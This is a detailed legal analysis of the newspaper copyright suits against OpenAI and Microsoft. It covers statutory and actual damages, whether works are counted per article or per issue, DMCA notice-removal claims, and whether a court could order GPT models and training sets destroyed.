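# Damages and destruction of models: the remedies sought in the newspaper suits against OpenAI

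## What the newspapers ask the court to order

The New York Times and a number of other news publishers are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for copying their articles to build its GPT models. Most of them are also suing Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI and supplied the computers used to train the models. Judge Sidney Stein of the federal district court in Manhattan is hearing the main group of cases together. The publishers want money, and The Times speaks of "billions of dollars". Some of them also want Stein to order the destruction of every model and training set (the stored text from which a model learns) that incorporates their work. By early December 2026 Stein had not decided whether OpenAI or Microsoft infringed anyone's copyright, so every remedy still depends on the publishers winning.

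### The suits

The New York Times (2026) says in a proposed new version of its complaint that it approached both companies in April 2023 about payment and technical safeguards, and that the talks failed. It sued on December 27, 2023. The Intercept, a nonprofit news organization, sued on February 28, 2024. On April 30, 2024, eight regional newspapers sued together: the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel, the Sun-Sentinel, the Mercury News, the Denver Post, the Orange County Register and the Pioneer Press. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, sued in June 2024. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable, PCMag and dozens of other sites, sued OpenAI alone in Delaware in April 2025.

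That same month, a dozen cases went to Stein's court as one proceeding, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). The proceeding includes book authors' suits and now Ziff Davis's case. More newspapers are still suing, including The Seattle Times and Newsday, which filed in Manhattan on September 4, 2026. In *Seattle Times v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), they stress how much the defendants earned, noting that visits to Microsoft's Bing search engine rose over 15% in the six weeks after it adopted OpenAI's technology.

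The law firms Susman Godfrey and Rothwell Figg represent The Times. Rothwell Figg also filed the Daily News group's suit, which probably explains why the two complaints list their remedies in nearly identical words.

### What The Times asks for

A complaint in a US court ends with a "prayer for relief", a list of what the plaintiff wants the judge to order. The list in the third amended complaint that The Times proposed on June 25, 2026, has five items.

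The Times first seeks "statutory damages, compensatory damages, restitution, disgorgement". Statutory damages are a sum that a US copyright owner may choose instead of proving its losses. They normally run from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, meaning the copier knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the possibility. The Times alleges willfulness. The other three terms cover what the paper lost, such as unpaid license fees, and what OpenAI and Microsoft gained from the copying.

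The only figure The New York Times gives for what it seeks is "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages". The closest it comes to a price for using its articles is to cite two existing licenses, which charge a business about ten dollars to photocopy an article and several thousand dollars to post one on a commercial website for up to a year. Neither license covers training a model. The June 2026 text still uses 2023 figures for the defendants' gains, valuing OpenAI at up to $90 billion and putting its revenue at $80 million a month. Ziff Davis (2025), in its original complaint, valued OpenAI at over $300 billion.

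The size of a statutory award depends on the number of works, and the parties dispute whether a work is an article or a whole newspaper issue. The Times claims more than 10 million registered works. The eight regional papers list their registrations by issue, and the figures in New York Daily News' *Complaint* (2024) total at least 73,000. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, says the publishers assert 10.8 million works.

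The Times also asks for a permanent injunction, a lasting court order to stop the "unlawful, unfair, and infringing conduct" the paper alleges. It does not specify how the companies would have to comply. They might buy licenses, block certain outputs or retrain their models, and a judge would have to decide which of these is enough.

The third request is more unusual. The Times wants Stein to order the destruction of every GPT model, every other LLM and every training set that contains its articles. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program that powers ChatGPT. The Times cites section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, which lets a court order the destruction or other disposal of infringing copies, and of the items used to make them, as part of its final judgment.

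The list ends with costs, attorneys' fees, and any other relief the court finds "appropriate, just, and equitable". That last phrase is boilerplate, but it lets The Times ask for something short of destruction without amending its complaint.

The June 2026 text marks its changes against the version of April 2025 and shows none to the demand for destruction. The Daily News group made the same demand in April 2024 and repeated it word for word in its own proposed revision, the *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026). On August 6, 2026, Stein refused to let either group file these revisions, but he objected to new theories about Microsoft's role. The passage of his order that appears in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) deals with claims, not remedies. The order gave both groups fifteen days to file complaints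 that conform to the ruling.

### What the other publishers ask for

The Daily News group's list matches The Times's. Ziff Davis's original complaint went further and asked for destruction twice. The first request resembles The Times's but adds OpenAI's "products" and "systems" to the models and training sets. The second covers any dataset or model that contains Ziff Davis's works "or that cannot be shown to have fully and permanently deleted" them. This wording puts the burden of proof on OpenAI. It also implies that the second request would not cover a model if OpenAI showed that the works were gone from it, though the first request has no such exception.

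The two nonprofits at first asked for much less. The Intercept's *Complaint* (2024) alleges violations of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, not copyright infringement. The act forbids removing a work's author, title and copyright notice where the copier has reason to know that this will help infringement, and it does not require the owner to have registered the work. The Intercept asked for at least $2,500 per violation, its fees, and an injunction making the defendants remove the stripped copies "from their training sets and any other repositories". The Center for Investigative Reporting's complaint, as it appears in HackerNoon's *CIR Seeks Statutory Damages, Injunctions, and Attorney Fees From OpenAI*, asked for the same kind of removal and extended it to all the center's registered works. The center has since amended its complaint, most recently in July 2026.

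If a court granted the nonprofits' original requests in full, OpenAI would have to delete articles from its storage but could probably keep running every model it had already trained, unless the judge read "any other repositories" to include models. That reading is a stretch, but perhaps not an absurd one given what The Times says about how models store text.

### Where the copies are

Each remedy attaches to a particular copy, so it helps to follow an article through the process.

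OpenAI first collects text by copying articles from publishers' websites with automated programs and by taking them from collections that others have already gathered. The Intercept names three collections behind the versions of ChatGPT before GPT-4: WebText and WebText2, which OpenAI built from links posted on Reddit, and Common Crawl, a copy of much of the internet. OpenAI has not disclosed what it used for GPT-4, so The Intercept searched public reconstructions of the older collections and found thousands of its articles. Ziff Davis had more direct evidence, because OpenAI had published a sample of WebText. Ziff Davis says the sample contains hundreds of its articles in full.

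The collected text is then stored as a training set. The Times alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft both infringed at this stage, because the training sets were on Microsoft's computers. These are the most ordinary copies in the case, since they are files that someone could find and delete.

Next, in training, the software breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, hides some of them, and has the model predict what is missing. After each attempt, it adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole training set. The New York Times says GPT-4 has about 1.76 trillion parameters; OpenAI did not disclose the size in its technical report. Training requires temporary copies of the text in computer memory. The finished model is a very large set of numbers, and no file in it corresponds to any one article.

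A model can sometimes reproduce long passages of its training text, given the right prompt. Researchers call the underlying effect memorization and the word-for-word output regurgitation. The Times concludes that the parameters "encode retrievable copies" of many works, and that the model is therefore itself an infringing copy. Much of the case for destroying models depends on that conclusion. If Judge Stein rejects it, the publishers would have to argue instead that a model is an article used to make copies.

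Finally, copies can arise in the output in two ways. A model may reproduce an article from its parameters, or the product may search the web when a user asks a question, fetch a relevant article, and pass the text to the model to quote or summarize. In the second case, the model need not have seen the article in training. Destroying GPT-4 would not stop this kind of copying, since the article would still be in Bing's index and another model could summarize it just as well. The publishers need the injunction to stop it.

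### Fair use

Fair use is the defense that some copying is lawful without a license. If it succeeds for a given use, the court orders no remedy for that use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on its market or value. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* argues that training is "transformative" because it extracts patterns to make something new, and that the company's models do not substitute for the originals. The Times replies that using its articles to build a product that takes its readers is not transformative. In June 2025, two federal judges in California sided with Anthropic and Meta on training in separate suits, though the judge in the Meta case wrote that such copying will often be illegal. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense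 In NYT IP Case* reports that the US Justice Department also supports the defense, and told Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability. Stein could find the training fair but the word-for-word output unfair. The publishers would then still have a claim to damages and an injunction over output, but a weaker case for destroying models.

### Where the case stands

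The suits have narrowed. In April 2025 Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead but dismissed the unfair competition claims and some of those under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. In June 2026 The Times dropped its claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) traces this to the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*, which set a standard of intent that OpenAI argued the paper could not meet. The Times then tried to add new allegations about Microsoft's part in the training. Whitford's *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* (2026) reports that Stein held the plaintiffs had not justified such a change so late in the case. The trademark claims of The Times and the Daily News group are also gone. The main surviving claim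 is direct infringement, which means that OpenAI and Microsoft made unlawful copies themselves, and the destruction demand rests mainly on this claim. The Times also still accuses Microsoft and several OpenAI companies of vicarious infringement, which means that they controlled and profited from copying by others. Both newspaper groups still have claims over the removal of copyright notices from their articles.

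In September 2026 the two sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. OpenAI and Microsoft filed their fair use arguments on September 4, and the news organizations filed their opposition on October 23. According to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*, the news organizations object that the companies want to copy entire articles freely. Between those two filings, OpenAI showed that the plaintiffs' lawyers had cited a study without disclosing that they had funded it, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. On November 6 Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, including the News/Media Alliance for the publishers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation for the defendants. He had not ruled on the motions by early December.

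Even a complete win for the publishers might not affect OpenAI's current products. The Times asks for the destruction of "all GPT or other LLM models" that incorporate its work, but its complaint is mostly about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the proceeding does not cover everything OpenAI has released. When Ziff Davis tried to add newer models, Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, paused that part of its case. The pause applies to nine models that were not otherwise at issue: GPT-5, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and six from OpenAI's "o" series (three versions of o1, two of o3, and o4-mini). Adding them, he reasoned, would require more witnesses and documents and delay a decision on the core copyright questions. By late 2025 OpenAI was promoting results from GPT-5.2, which is newer than any of these. An order limited to the models now before Stein would therefore cover only older ones, though Ziff Davis can still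 pursue its claims about the nine newer models later.

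## How statutory damages are counted

If the publishers win, the amount OpenAI owes will depend largely on the number of works. In The Times's case alone, that number could be six million or about 35,000.

### The basic rules

*17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement* makes an infringer liable for either statutory damages or the copyright owner's actual damages plus any profits from the copying that those damages do not already include. The owner can choose between them at any time before final judgment, so The Times can present evidence for both and take whichever looks larger.

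Statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement. Under the U.S. Code, a single award covers "all infringements involved in the action, with respect to any one work", so the common description of the top figure as "$150,000 per infringement" is wrong. If OpenAI copied an article into a training set, then again to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, The Times would get one award for that article. That award would also cover Microsoft's liability if the two companies were jointly liable for the copying. The U.S. Code's *Historical and Revision Notes* explain that the amounts multiply only with the number of works. Three infringed works would bring between $2,250 and $90,000 at today's ordinary rates.

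Eligibility for statutory damages also depends on registration. Under section 412 (U.S. Code, *Registration as prerequisite to certain remedies for infringement*, 2026), an owner can't recover statutory damages or attorney's fees if the copying began before it registered the work, unless it registered within three months of first publication. A newspaper that left its web stories unregistered for years might therefore be unable to recover either for those stories, though it could still sue for actual damages once it registered them.

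Section 504 has the "court" set the amount, but in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998) the Supreme Court held that either side can demand a jury. The choice can greatly change the award, as in *Feltner*, where the trial judge awarded $8.8 million for 440 television episodes and the jury at the retrial awarded $31.68 million. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that Judge Stein is expected to decide in the coming months whether all or part of the newspaper case should go to trial in 2027.

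The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Stein, lists several factors for a jury to weigh in setting the amount, including the infringer's state of mind, what the infringer saved and earned, what the copyright owner lost, and how large an award would deter others. So evidence about license prices and lost readers matters even if The Times chooses statutory damages.

### Articles or issues

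The Times is suing over 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024, according to PPC Land. The range probably starts in 1928 because the 95-year copyright term for old newspapers had already expired for anything earlier when The Times sued. A daily paper would have published at most about 35,400 issues in that time.

| What counts as one work | Number of works | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
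|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each article | 6,030,928 | $4.5 billion | $181 billion | $905 billion |
| Each daily issue | about 35,400 | $27 million | $1.1 billion | $5.3 billion |

These illustrative totals assume that The Times proves infringement of everything on its list and that everything on it meets the registration rule. They still show how much the unit matters. If damages are counted by article, the lowest award a jury could give would be $4.5 billion. If they are counted by issue, the jury would have to find willfulness and award nearly the maximum to reach that sum.

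The dispute comes from one sentence in section 504: "all the parts of a compilation or derivative work constitute one work". The Copyright Act defines compilations to include collective works, and its first example of a collective work is a periodical issue, which helps OpenAI. The publishers have asked Stein to rule that damages are still counted per article, and they repeated the argument in October, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). OpenAI opposes the request, as PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports.

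Two Second Circuit decisions about music are the closest guides. In *Bryant v. Media Right* (2010), two songwriters had released their songs on two albums, and the defendants sold copies online. The court allowed one award per album, because the count depended on whether the *owner* had issued the works separately or together as a unit. This held even though individual songs might have their own copyrights, or might each have a value of their own, which is the test some other appeals courts use.

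*EMI v. MP3tunes* (2016) also involved songs from albums, but the record companies had sold them as individual tracks too. The Second Circuit upheld separate awards for those songs.

*EMI* helps the publishers with anything they put online as a separate page. A reader can open one Times article without getting the rest of that day's paper, much as a listener can buy one track. *Bryant* helps OpenAI with the print archive, because The Times sold a 1950 article only as part of an issue. Under *Bryant*, OpenAI's copying of web pages one at a time does not affect the number of works, which depends on how the owner published them. The Daily News group lists its registrations by issue, but that should not matter much either.

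For the older articles, the Times can respond that it later made much of its archive available online, article by article. If it is enough that an article was available separately when it was copied, those articles could count separately. OpenAI could reply that the paper first issued them as a unit and that a digital archive does not change that. Neither music case fully settles the question.

A split ruling therefore seems quite possible, with the court counting web articles one by one and older ones by issue. According to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), two-thirds of The Times's asserted works appeared before 1981 and over 95% before November 2015. The Times launched its website in 1996, so the number of articles from the web era must be between about 300,000 and two million. At $750 each, the minimum award for these articles would be roughly $0.2 billion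 to $1.5 billion. The older issues would add less than $20 million.

### Which works count at all

OpenAI also disputes the ownership and registration of millions of articles, which could reduce the number of works counted. Ownership is an issue because newspapers also print wire-service reports and freelance pieces, and registering an issue of the paper does not give the publisher the copyright in a story that somebody else owns.

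OpenAI also says there is no evidence that it copied many of the works. By its account, the publishers' own experts contend that it used only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million asserted works in training. Excluding the other 4.5 million or so, at $750 each, would lower the minimum by about $3.4 billion if damages are counted per article. If they are counted per issue, the minimum might fall very little, because one infringed article could be enough for the whole issue to count.

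The Times and the Daily News group want Stein to find infringement without a trial only where 80% of an article's three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. Weaker matches would go to a jury. These thresholds are fairly demanding and exclude chance overlaps in stock phrases.

Some of the works may also have little or no copyright protection. OpenAI points to a 1941 list of sports results, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics, and a tally of one day's snowfall in Colorado. Copyright does not cover facts, so a bare list might not qualify for damages. But a short article with a little original expression would still qualify for at least $750, which is presumably one reason OpenAI prefers to count issues rather than articles.

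### Willfulness

A jury can award more than $30,000 per work only if the publishers prove willfulness. Some of their better evidence concerns the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a collection of more than 1.8 million articles published between January 1987 and June 2007. OpenAI got it from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data to researchers. The license allowed only non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development, PPC Land reports. If OpenAI used the corpus to build a commercial product, it would have a hard time arguing that nobody there knew the license's limits.

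OpenAI denies that it fine-tuned GPT-3 on the corpus. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of text. As PayAuthors summarizes it, the denial does not rule out other uses of the corpus or its use with other models. But having a file under a research license does not prove misuse.

The publishers also say they objected through their websites' terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. The Times's approach to OpenAI in April 2023 could matter for copying after that date, though not for earlier models. There may be more evidence that is not yet public. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to hand over parts of its president's journal. The order does not show that the journal contains anything damaging.

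OpenAI says that it used Common Crawl data subject to that organization's rules for respecting websites' instructions to bots, did not bypass paywalls, and used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains. The blocklist suggests that OpenAI tried to avoid the articles, but also that it knew there was a reason to. OpenAI's best argument is probably that it reasonably believed training was fair use. Two federal judges and the Justice Department have since taken its side on training, at least in part, which makes the belief look less reckless even if Stein rejects it.

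### Whether the Constitution caps the total

A judge who thinks $4.5 billion is too much cannot award less than $750 per work. OpenAI would need to argue that the total violates due process. Under the Supreme Court's main test, from *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), a penalty violates due process if it is wholly out of proportion to the offense and obviously unreasonable. The test is lenient; in that case, the court upheld a $75 penalty for a 66-cent overcharge.

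Appeals courts have since upheld large awards against people who shared music online, including $222,000 for 24 songs and $675,000 for 30. A per-article award to The Times could raise a different problem, because a modest sum for each article would be multiplied by millions. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, faced this problem in *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), where a company owed $925 million for 1.85 million automated calls at the legal minimum of $500 each. It held that a total can be unconstitutional even when each part of it is lawful, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether this total was.

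That decision does not bind Stein, although the Second Circuit has raised a similar concern about class actions. The Times could answer that it is a single owner suing over its own works and that Congress set the statutory minimum. A due process challenge to a multibillion-dollar award looks serious, but nobody can say how large the award would have to be for the challenge to succeed.

### Actual damages

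If The Times chose actual damages instead, it would have to prove its loss. The obvious measure is the license fee that OpenAI did not pay. The Second Circuit accepts this measure and bases the fee on what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller.

Licensing deals now provide some real prices for journalism. In May 2025 The Times licensed its journalism to Amazon for use in products such as Alexa and for training Amazon's models. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon pays $20 million to $25 million a year. It also reported that OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp, the Journal's publisher, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Ten years at Amazon's top rate would come to $250 million, about one-eighteenth of the minimum statutory damages if they are counted per article.

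Each side would object to using these deals as they stand. The deals include the right to display current news, so OpenAI could say that training on old articles is worth less. The Times could say that free copying had already driven the price down. The publishers also stress in their brief that the defendants' experts admit the models did not need news content to generalize. This helps the publishers argue that the copying was unjustified, but it could also weaken their case for a high price, because buyers usually pay less for what they do not need.

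The Times's chief executive said in August 2026 that the company spends close to $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, PPC Land reports. That is about $4,000 per work, several times the $750 statutory minimum. But the cost of producing an article doesn't measure what The Times lost when OpenAI copied it.

The other possible loss is readers. Avi Goldfarb, an economist hired by OpenAI, used data on individual users to test whether people visited the publishers' websites less after they started using ChatGPT. He found no effect. Goldfarb lacked enough individual data for The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he looked at their overall traffic and again found no effect. OpenAI adds that The Times's revenue has grown since ChatGPT's release and that the paper passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025.

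The revenue figures are weak evidence, since the paper might have grown faster without ChatGPT. Goldfarb's study is more relevant, and OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticized it without producing their own traffic analysis. The publishers have Microsoft's internal records, which show that people clicked through to their sites less often from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search, though the figures are redacted in the public version of their brief. Even if the publishers lost no traffic, they could still claim an unpaid license fee.

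The Times could also seek the defendants' profits. It would only have to prove gross revenue, and OpenAI would then have to prove its costs and how much of the revenue came from things other than the articles. But the Second Circuit requires the revenue to be reasonably related to the infringement. In *On Davis v. The Gap* (2001), a designer whose eyewear appeared in an advertisement could not rely on the clothing company's total revenue. One newspaper's contribution to a model trained on a large part of the internet would be very hard to isolate, which makes statutory damages more attractive for any work that qualifies.

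### Removed copyright notices

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows separate damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation involving removed copyright notices, so a thousand violations would total between $2.5 million and $25 million. The claim doesn't require copyright registration, and section 504's rule that a compilation is one work doesn't apply to it. That makes it especially useful to The Intercept, whose claim a judge allowed to proceed in November 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Core copyright violation claim moves ahead in The Intercept's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2024). In Stein's April 2025 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) also found that the Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting had stated such claims against OpenAI, but it found The Times's version inadequate at that point.

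To win this claim, a publisher must show that OpenAI removed the copyright notice intentionally, in addition to showing the link to infringement. OpenAI says its scripts extracted the readable text from web pages and left behind the surrounding code, which sometimes contains the author's name or the copyright notice, so the loss of the notice was a side effect. The publishers reply that OpenAI designed its extraction tools to strip the notices.

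OpenAI relies on a 2026 Second Circuit decision about Shutterstock, a stock photo company that removed such data from every image that users uploaded. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *McGucken v. Shutterstock Inc* explains that the photographer lost this claim because he lacked evidence of the company's knowledge or intent. Shutterstock had removed the data mainly to avoid viruses and the spread of personal information. The decision helps OpenAI, though the publishers can try to distinguish it with evidence about why OpenAI built its tools as it did. OpenAI also argues that if training is fair use, there was no infringement that removing a notice could have helped.

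On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit made it easier for publishers to bring the claim. Raw Story and AlterNet, two online news outlets, had sued OpenAI in February 2024, and a judge dismissed their case that November because they had not shown a concrete injury. *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Patton, 2026) describes the case as a copyright infringement suit, but it rests on the removed notices. The appeals court threw out the dismissal and told the lower court to let the outlets amend their complaint (Raw Story, 2026).

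Judge Richard Wesley's opinion for the 2–1 majority found an injury in the extraction process itself, because the outlets plausibly alleged that it involved making unauthorized copies of their articles. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the outlets would have suffered the same harm with the notices left in place (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). The majority did not decide whether losing a notice is an injury by itself.

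The ruling binds Stein and should help the other publishers show they have a right to sue. It does not help them prove intent, and it awards no money. Because the majority accepted the copying as the injury, OpenAI may argue that a fair use ruling would greatly weaken the claim.

### The Anthropic settlement

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay book authors and publishers $1.5 billion, the largest reported payment in an AI copyright case so far. The settlement covers about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each before lawyers' fees, which is four times the statutory minimum and a tenth of the ordinary maximum. At that rate, The Times would get about $106 million if each issue counted as one work, or $18 billion if each article did, so the settlement is not much use as a guide until a court decides which to count.

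Anthropic had downloaded the books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, whereas OpenAI took most of the news articles from the open web. A book is also usually worth more than a news story. The judge in Anthropic's case had ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, so Anthropic paid for how it acquired the books. The eligible books had to meet registration conditions much like those in section 412.

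Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two libraries and any copies, except those it was legally required to preserve. It did not have to destroy any of its models.

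## Whether a court could order a GPT model destroyed

Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated files as part of a settlement, but the Times wants Judge Stein to use section 503(b) of the Copyright Act to order OpenAI to destroy its models. The Times has a respectable argument that the section covers GPT models. It will have a much harder time persuading Stein to order the destruction of a model that people still use.

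### What section 503(b) covers

According to FindLaw's *Remedies for infringement*, a court "may order the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of copies it finds were made or used in violation of the owner's rights, as part of a final judgment. The power also covers "plates, molds, matrices, masters, tapes, film negatives, or other articles" that could be used to reproduce such copies.

The word "may" leaves the decision to the judge. The previous statute provided only for handing over infringing articles for destruction. According to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress wanted more flexibility, so that a court could have the articles sold, give them to the plaintiff, or choose some other outcome that would "avoid needless waste". Stein could therefore decide that section 503(b) covers GPT-4 and still leave it intact.

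While a suit is pending, a court can impound allegedly infringing copies under a separate provision (Justia, *Remedies for infringement*, 2024). The Times's list of remedies omits impoundment but includes an injunction, which could stop OpenAI from using a model without taking the model away. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) argues that if a model is an infringing copy, destroying it adds little to a permanent injunction except that destruction can't be undone. Under an injunction, OpenAI could store the model and use it again if the law changed or the publishers sold it a license. If it had deleted the model, it would have to pay for all the computing again.

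The training sets are the easier case for The Times, because they hold articles in full. If Stein finds that OpenAI infringed by making them, they are infringing copies in the ordinary sense. He could order OpenAI to remove only the infringing articles instead of wiping whole collections, since, as Lee and colleagues point out, removing a work from a dataset mostly means searching for it. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training sets efficiently. The publishers say in a motion for sanctions that this was untrue (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

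### Whether a model is a copy

US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the help of a machine. A device that stores GPT-4's parameters can meet this definition even though nobody can read an article by looking at them, just as a DVD is a copy of a film that nobody can watch without a player. The Times has to show that the parameters contain its articles in a form that someone can extract.

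Experts on both sides have tried to get them out. The figures below, including those for the publishers' experts, come from the brief that OpenAI filed in September 2026, so they are the results OpenAI chose to stress.

| Who ran the test | What they did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Searched a sample of 20 million real ChatGPT conversations | 24 word-for-word passages |
| OpenAI's expert | Asked the models about 710 randomly chosen articles and collected over 68,000 outputs | No regurgitation |
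| OpenAI's expert | Used over 9,400 prompts designed to extract text from 19 articles, one from each news outlet | On average, 2.3% of the content |
| Experts for The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Used over 250 million prompts, non-public models, and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users don't have | Parts of under 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

The publishers' experts also searched real conversations and, by OpenAI's account, found regurgitation about as rare as OpenAI's expert did. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words.

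The real conversations are good evidence of how often users receive an article's text, which matters for harm, but poor evidence of what a model has memorized, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for old articles. The 250 million forced prompts are more useful for assessing memorization. Even small percentages can represent many articles, since 2.6% of the 10.8 million asserted works would be about 280,000. But 4.4% of an 800-word article is only about 35 words, or a sentence or two. A court might decide that this is too little to infringe, or that the model contains copies of some passages but not of whole articles. However, failing to extract an article doesn't prove that the model doesn't contain it.

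The publishers object to the sample of 20 million conversations. In their sanctions motion, they say that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into an unsearchable form, and kept deleting after the court ordered it to stop. They also say it replaced millions of the conversations they had requested with others. They want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to tell the jury that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. If the court agrees, OpenAI could no longer use the figure of 24. The evidence from the forced prompts would remain, since the publishers' own experts ran those tests.

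Two European courts, ruling within a week of each other, reached opposite conclusions on whether a model can be a copy of the works it was trained on. On November 11, 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had largely reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in answer to simple requests. The court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that holding them in the parameters was a reproduction under German law. It granted an injunction, disclosure and damages but did not order the models destroyed. OpenAI could appeal.

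A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled mostly against Getty Images, a photo agency, in its suit against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had argued that the model was an "infringing copy" under UK law. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

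The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the facts were different. In the Munich case the model reproduced the lyrics almost in full, while in the London case the judge accepted that the model did not contain the photographs. Neither decision binds Stein. The Times can cite the Munich ruling for any article it can extract at length, and OpenAI can cite the London ruling for the vast majority of articles, from which nobody has extracted anything. Song lyrics are also short and appear on many websites, which makes them easier for a model to memorize than a news story that appears on one or two.

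If GPT-4 can produce infringing copies, the Times could also argue that the model is one of the "other articles" that section 503(b) applies to, whatever it contains. Lee and colleagues think this could work. They note that courts have applied the section to computers and manufacturing equipment that also had lawful uses, and that it might also cover the software around a model. OpenAI could reply that the section lists plates and film negatives, which people make to copy particular works, whereas a GPT model is more like a printing press. That is a reasonable reading of the list, but the decisions about computers weaken it.

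The argument that a GPT model is equipment for making infringing outputs would matter most if Judge Stein found the training fair but some of the output unlawful. Making the model would then presumably have been lawful too, so the publishers could no longer call the model itself an infringing copy and would have to rely on the equipment argument. By OpenAI's figures, the model makes very few infringing outputs.

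### Whether a judge should use the power

*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) explains that courts deciding whether to order destruction use the same four-part test as for a permanent injunction. The test comes from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case in which the Supreme Court held that a winning plaintiff does not automatically get an injunction. The plaintiff must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that money is inadequate, that the balance of hardships favors the order, and that the order would not harm the public interest. Four justices added, in a passage OpenAI will surely quote, that money may well be enough when an invention is a small component of a product and the owner wants an injunction mainly for leverage in negotiations.

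The Second Circuit brought the test into copyright in *Salinger v. Colting* (2010). J. D. Salinger had won a preliminary injunction against an unauthorized sequel to *The Catcher in the Rye*. The appeals court thought he would probably win, but it sent the injunction back because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm without requiring proof. It also recognized that money often fails to protect an owner's right to refuse use of a work, so a publisher with evidence can still show irreparable harm.

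The Times's evidence of irreparable harm is mixed. OpenAI's economist found no loss of readers, and Roberts (2026), in *Disgorgement & Destruction*, thinks that past offers to license undercut any claim that the harm is irreparable. The Times discussed payment with OpenAI in 2023 and later sold a license to Amazon. Its claim for damages could also weaken its case for destruction, because a publisher that had just won billions of dollars would struggle to explain why money is inadequate.

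Damages mostly compensate for past infringement. Wilf-Townsend notes that a company will probably keep using a valuable model if doing so brings no further penalty. Damages alone would then work as a license that the publishers never agreed to sell, at a price they did not set. Roberts, who shares some of this concern, thinks strong remedies will be essential if companies keep pushing the limits because they expect lenient courts. But she also says that complete destruction would usually go further than the infringement justifies, and that a court should not use it to punish.

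The balance of hardships is probably The Times's weakest point. Wilf-Townsend objects to what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which one unlawful 500-word blog post could lead to the destruction of an entire model. He calculates that Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009% of the 13 trillion tokens on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. The Times's archive is far larger, but if GPT-4 trained once on all six million articles the paper is suing over, they would come to about six billion tokens, or 0.05% of the total, assuming 750 words per article. Good journalism may be worth more to a model than the average web page, and OpenAI may have used some of it repeatedly. Even so, the articles would have to be worth a great deal more than the average page to account for most of GPT-4's value.

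A rule like that would also let anyone who owned a small part of the data threaten the whole company, and OpenAI would pay far more than the articles were worth to remove the threat. A destruction order might therefore never be carried out, because The Times could sell OpenAI its right to enforce it. Wilf-Townsend has no objection to such a sale when the plaintiff's data account for most of the model's value. Otherwise he considers it close to extortion.

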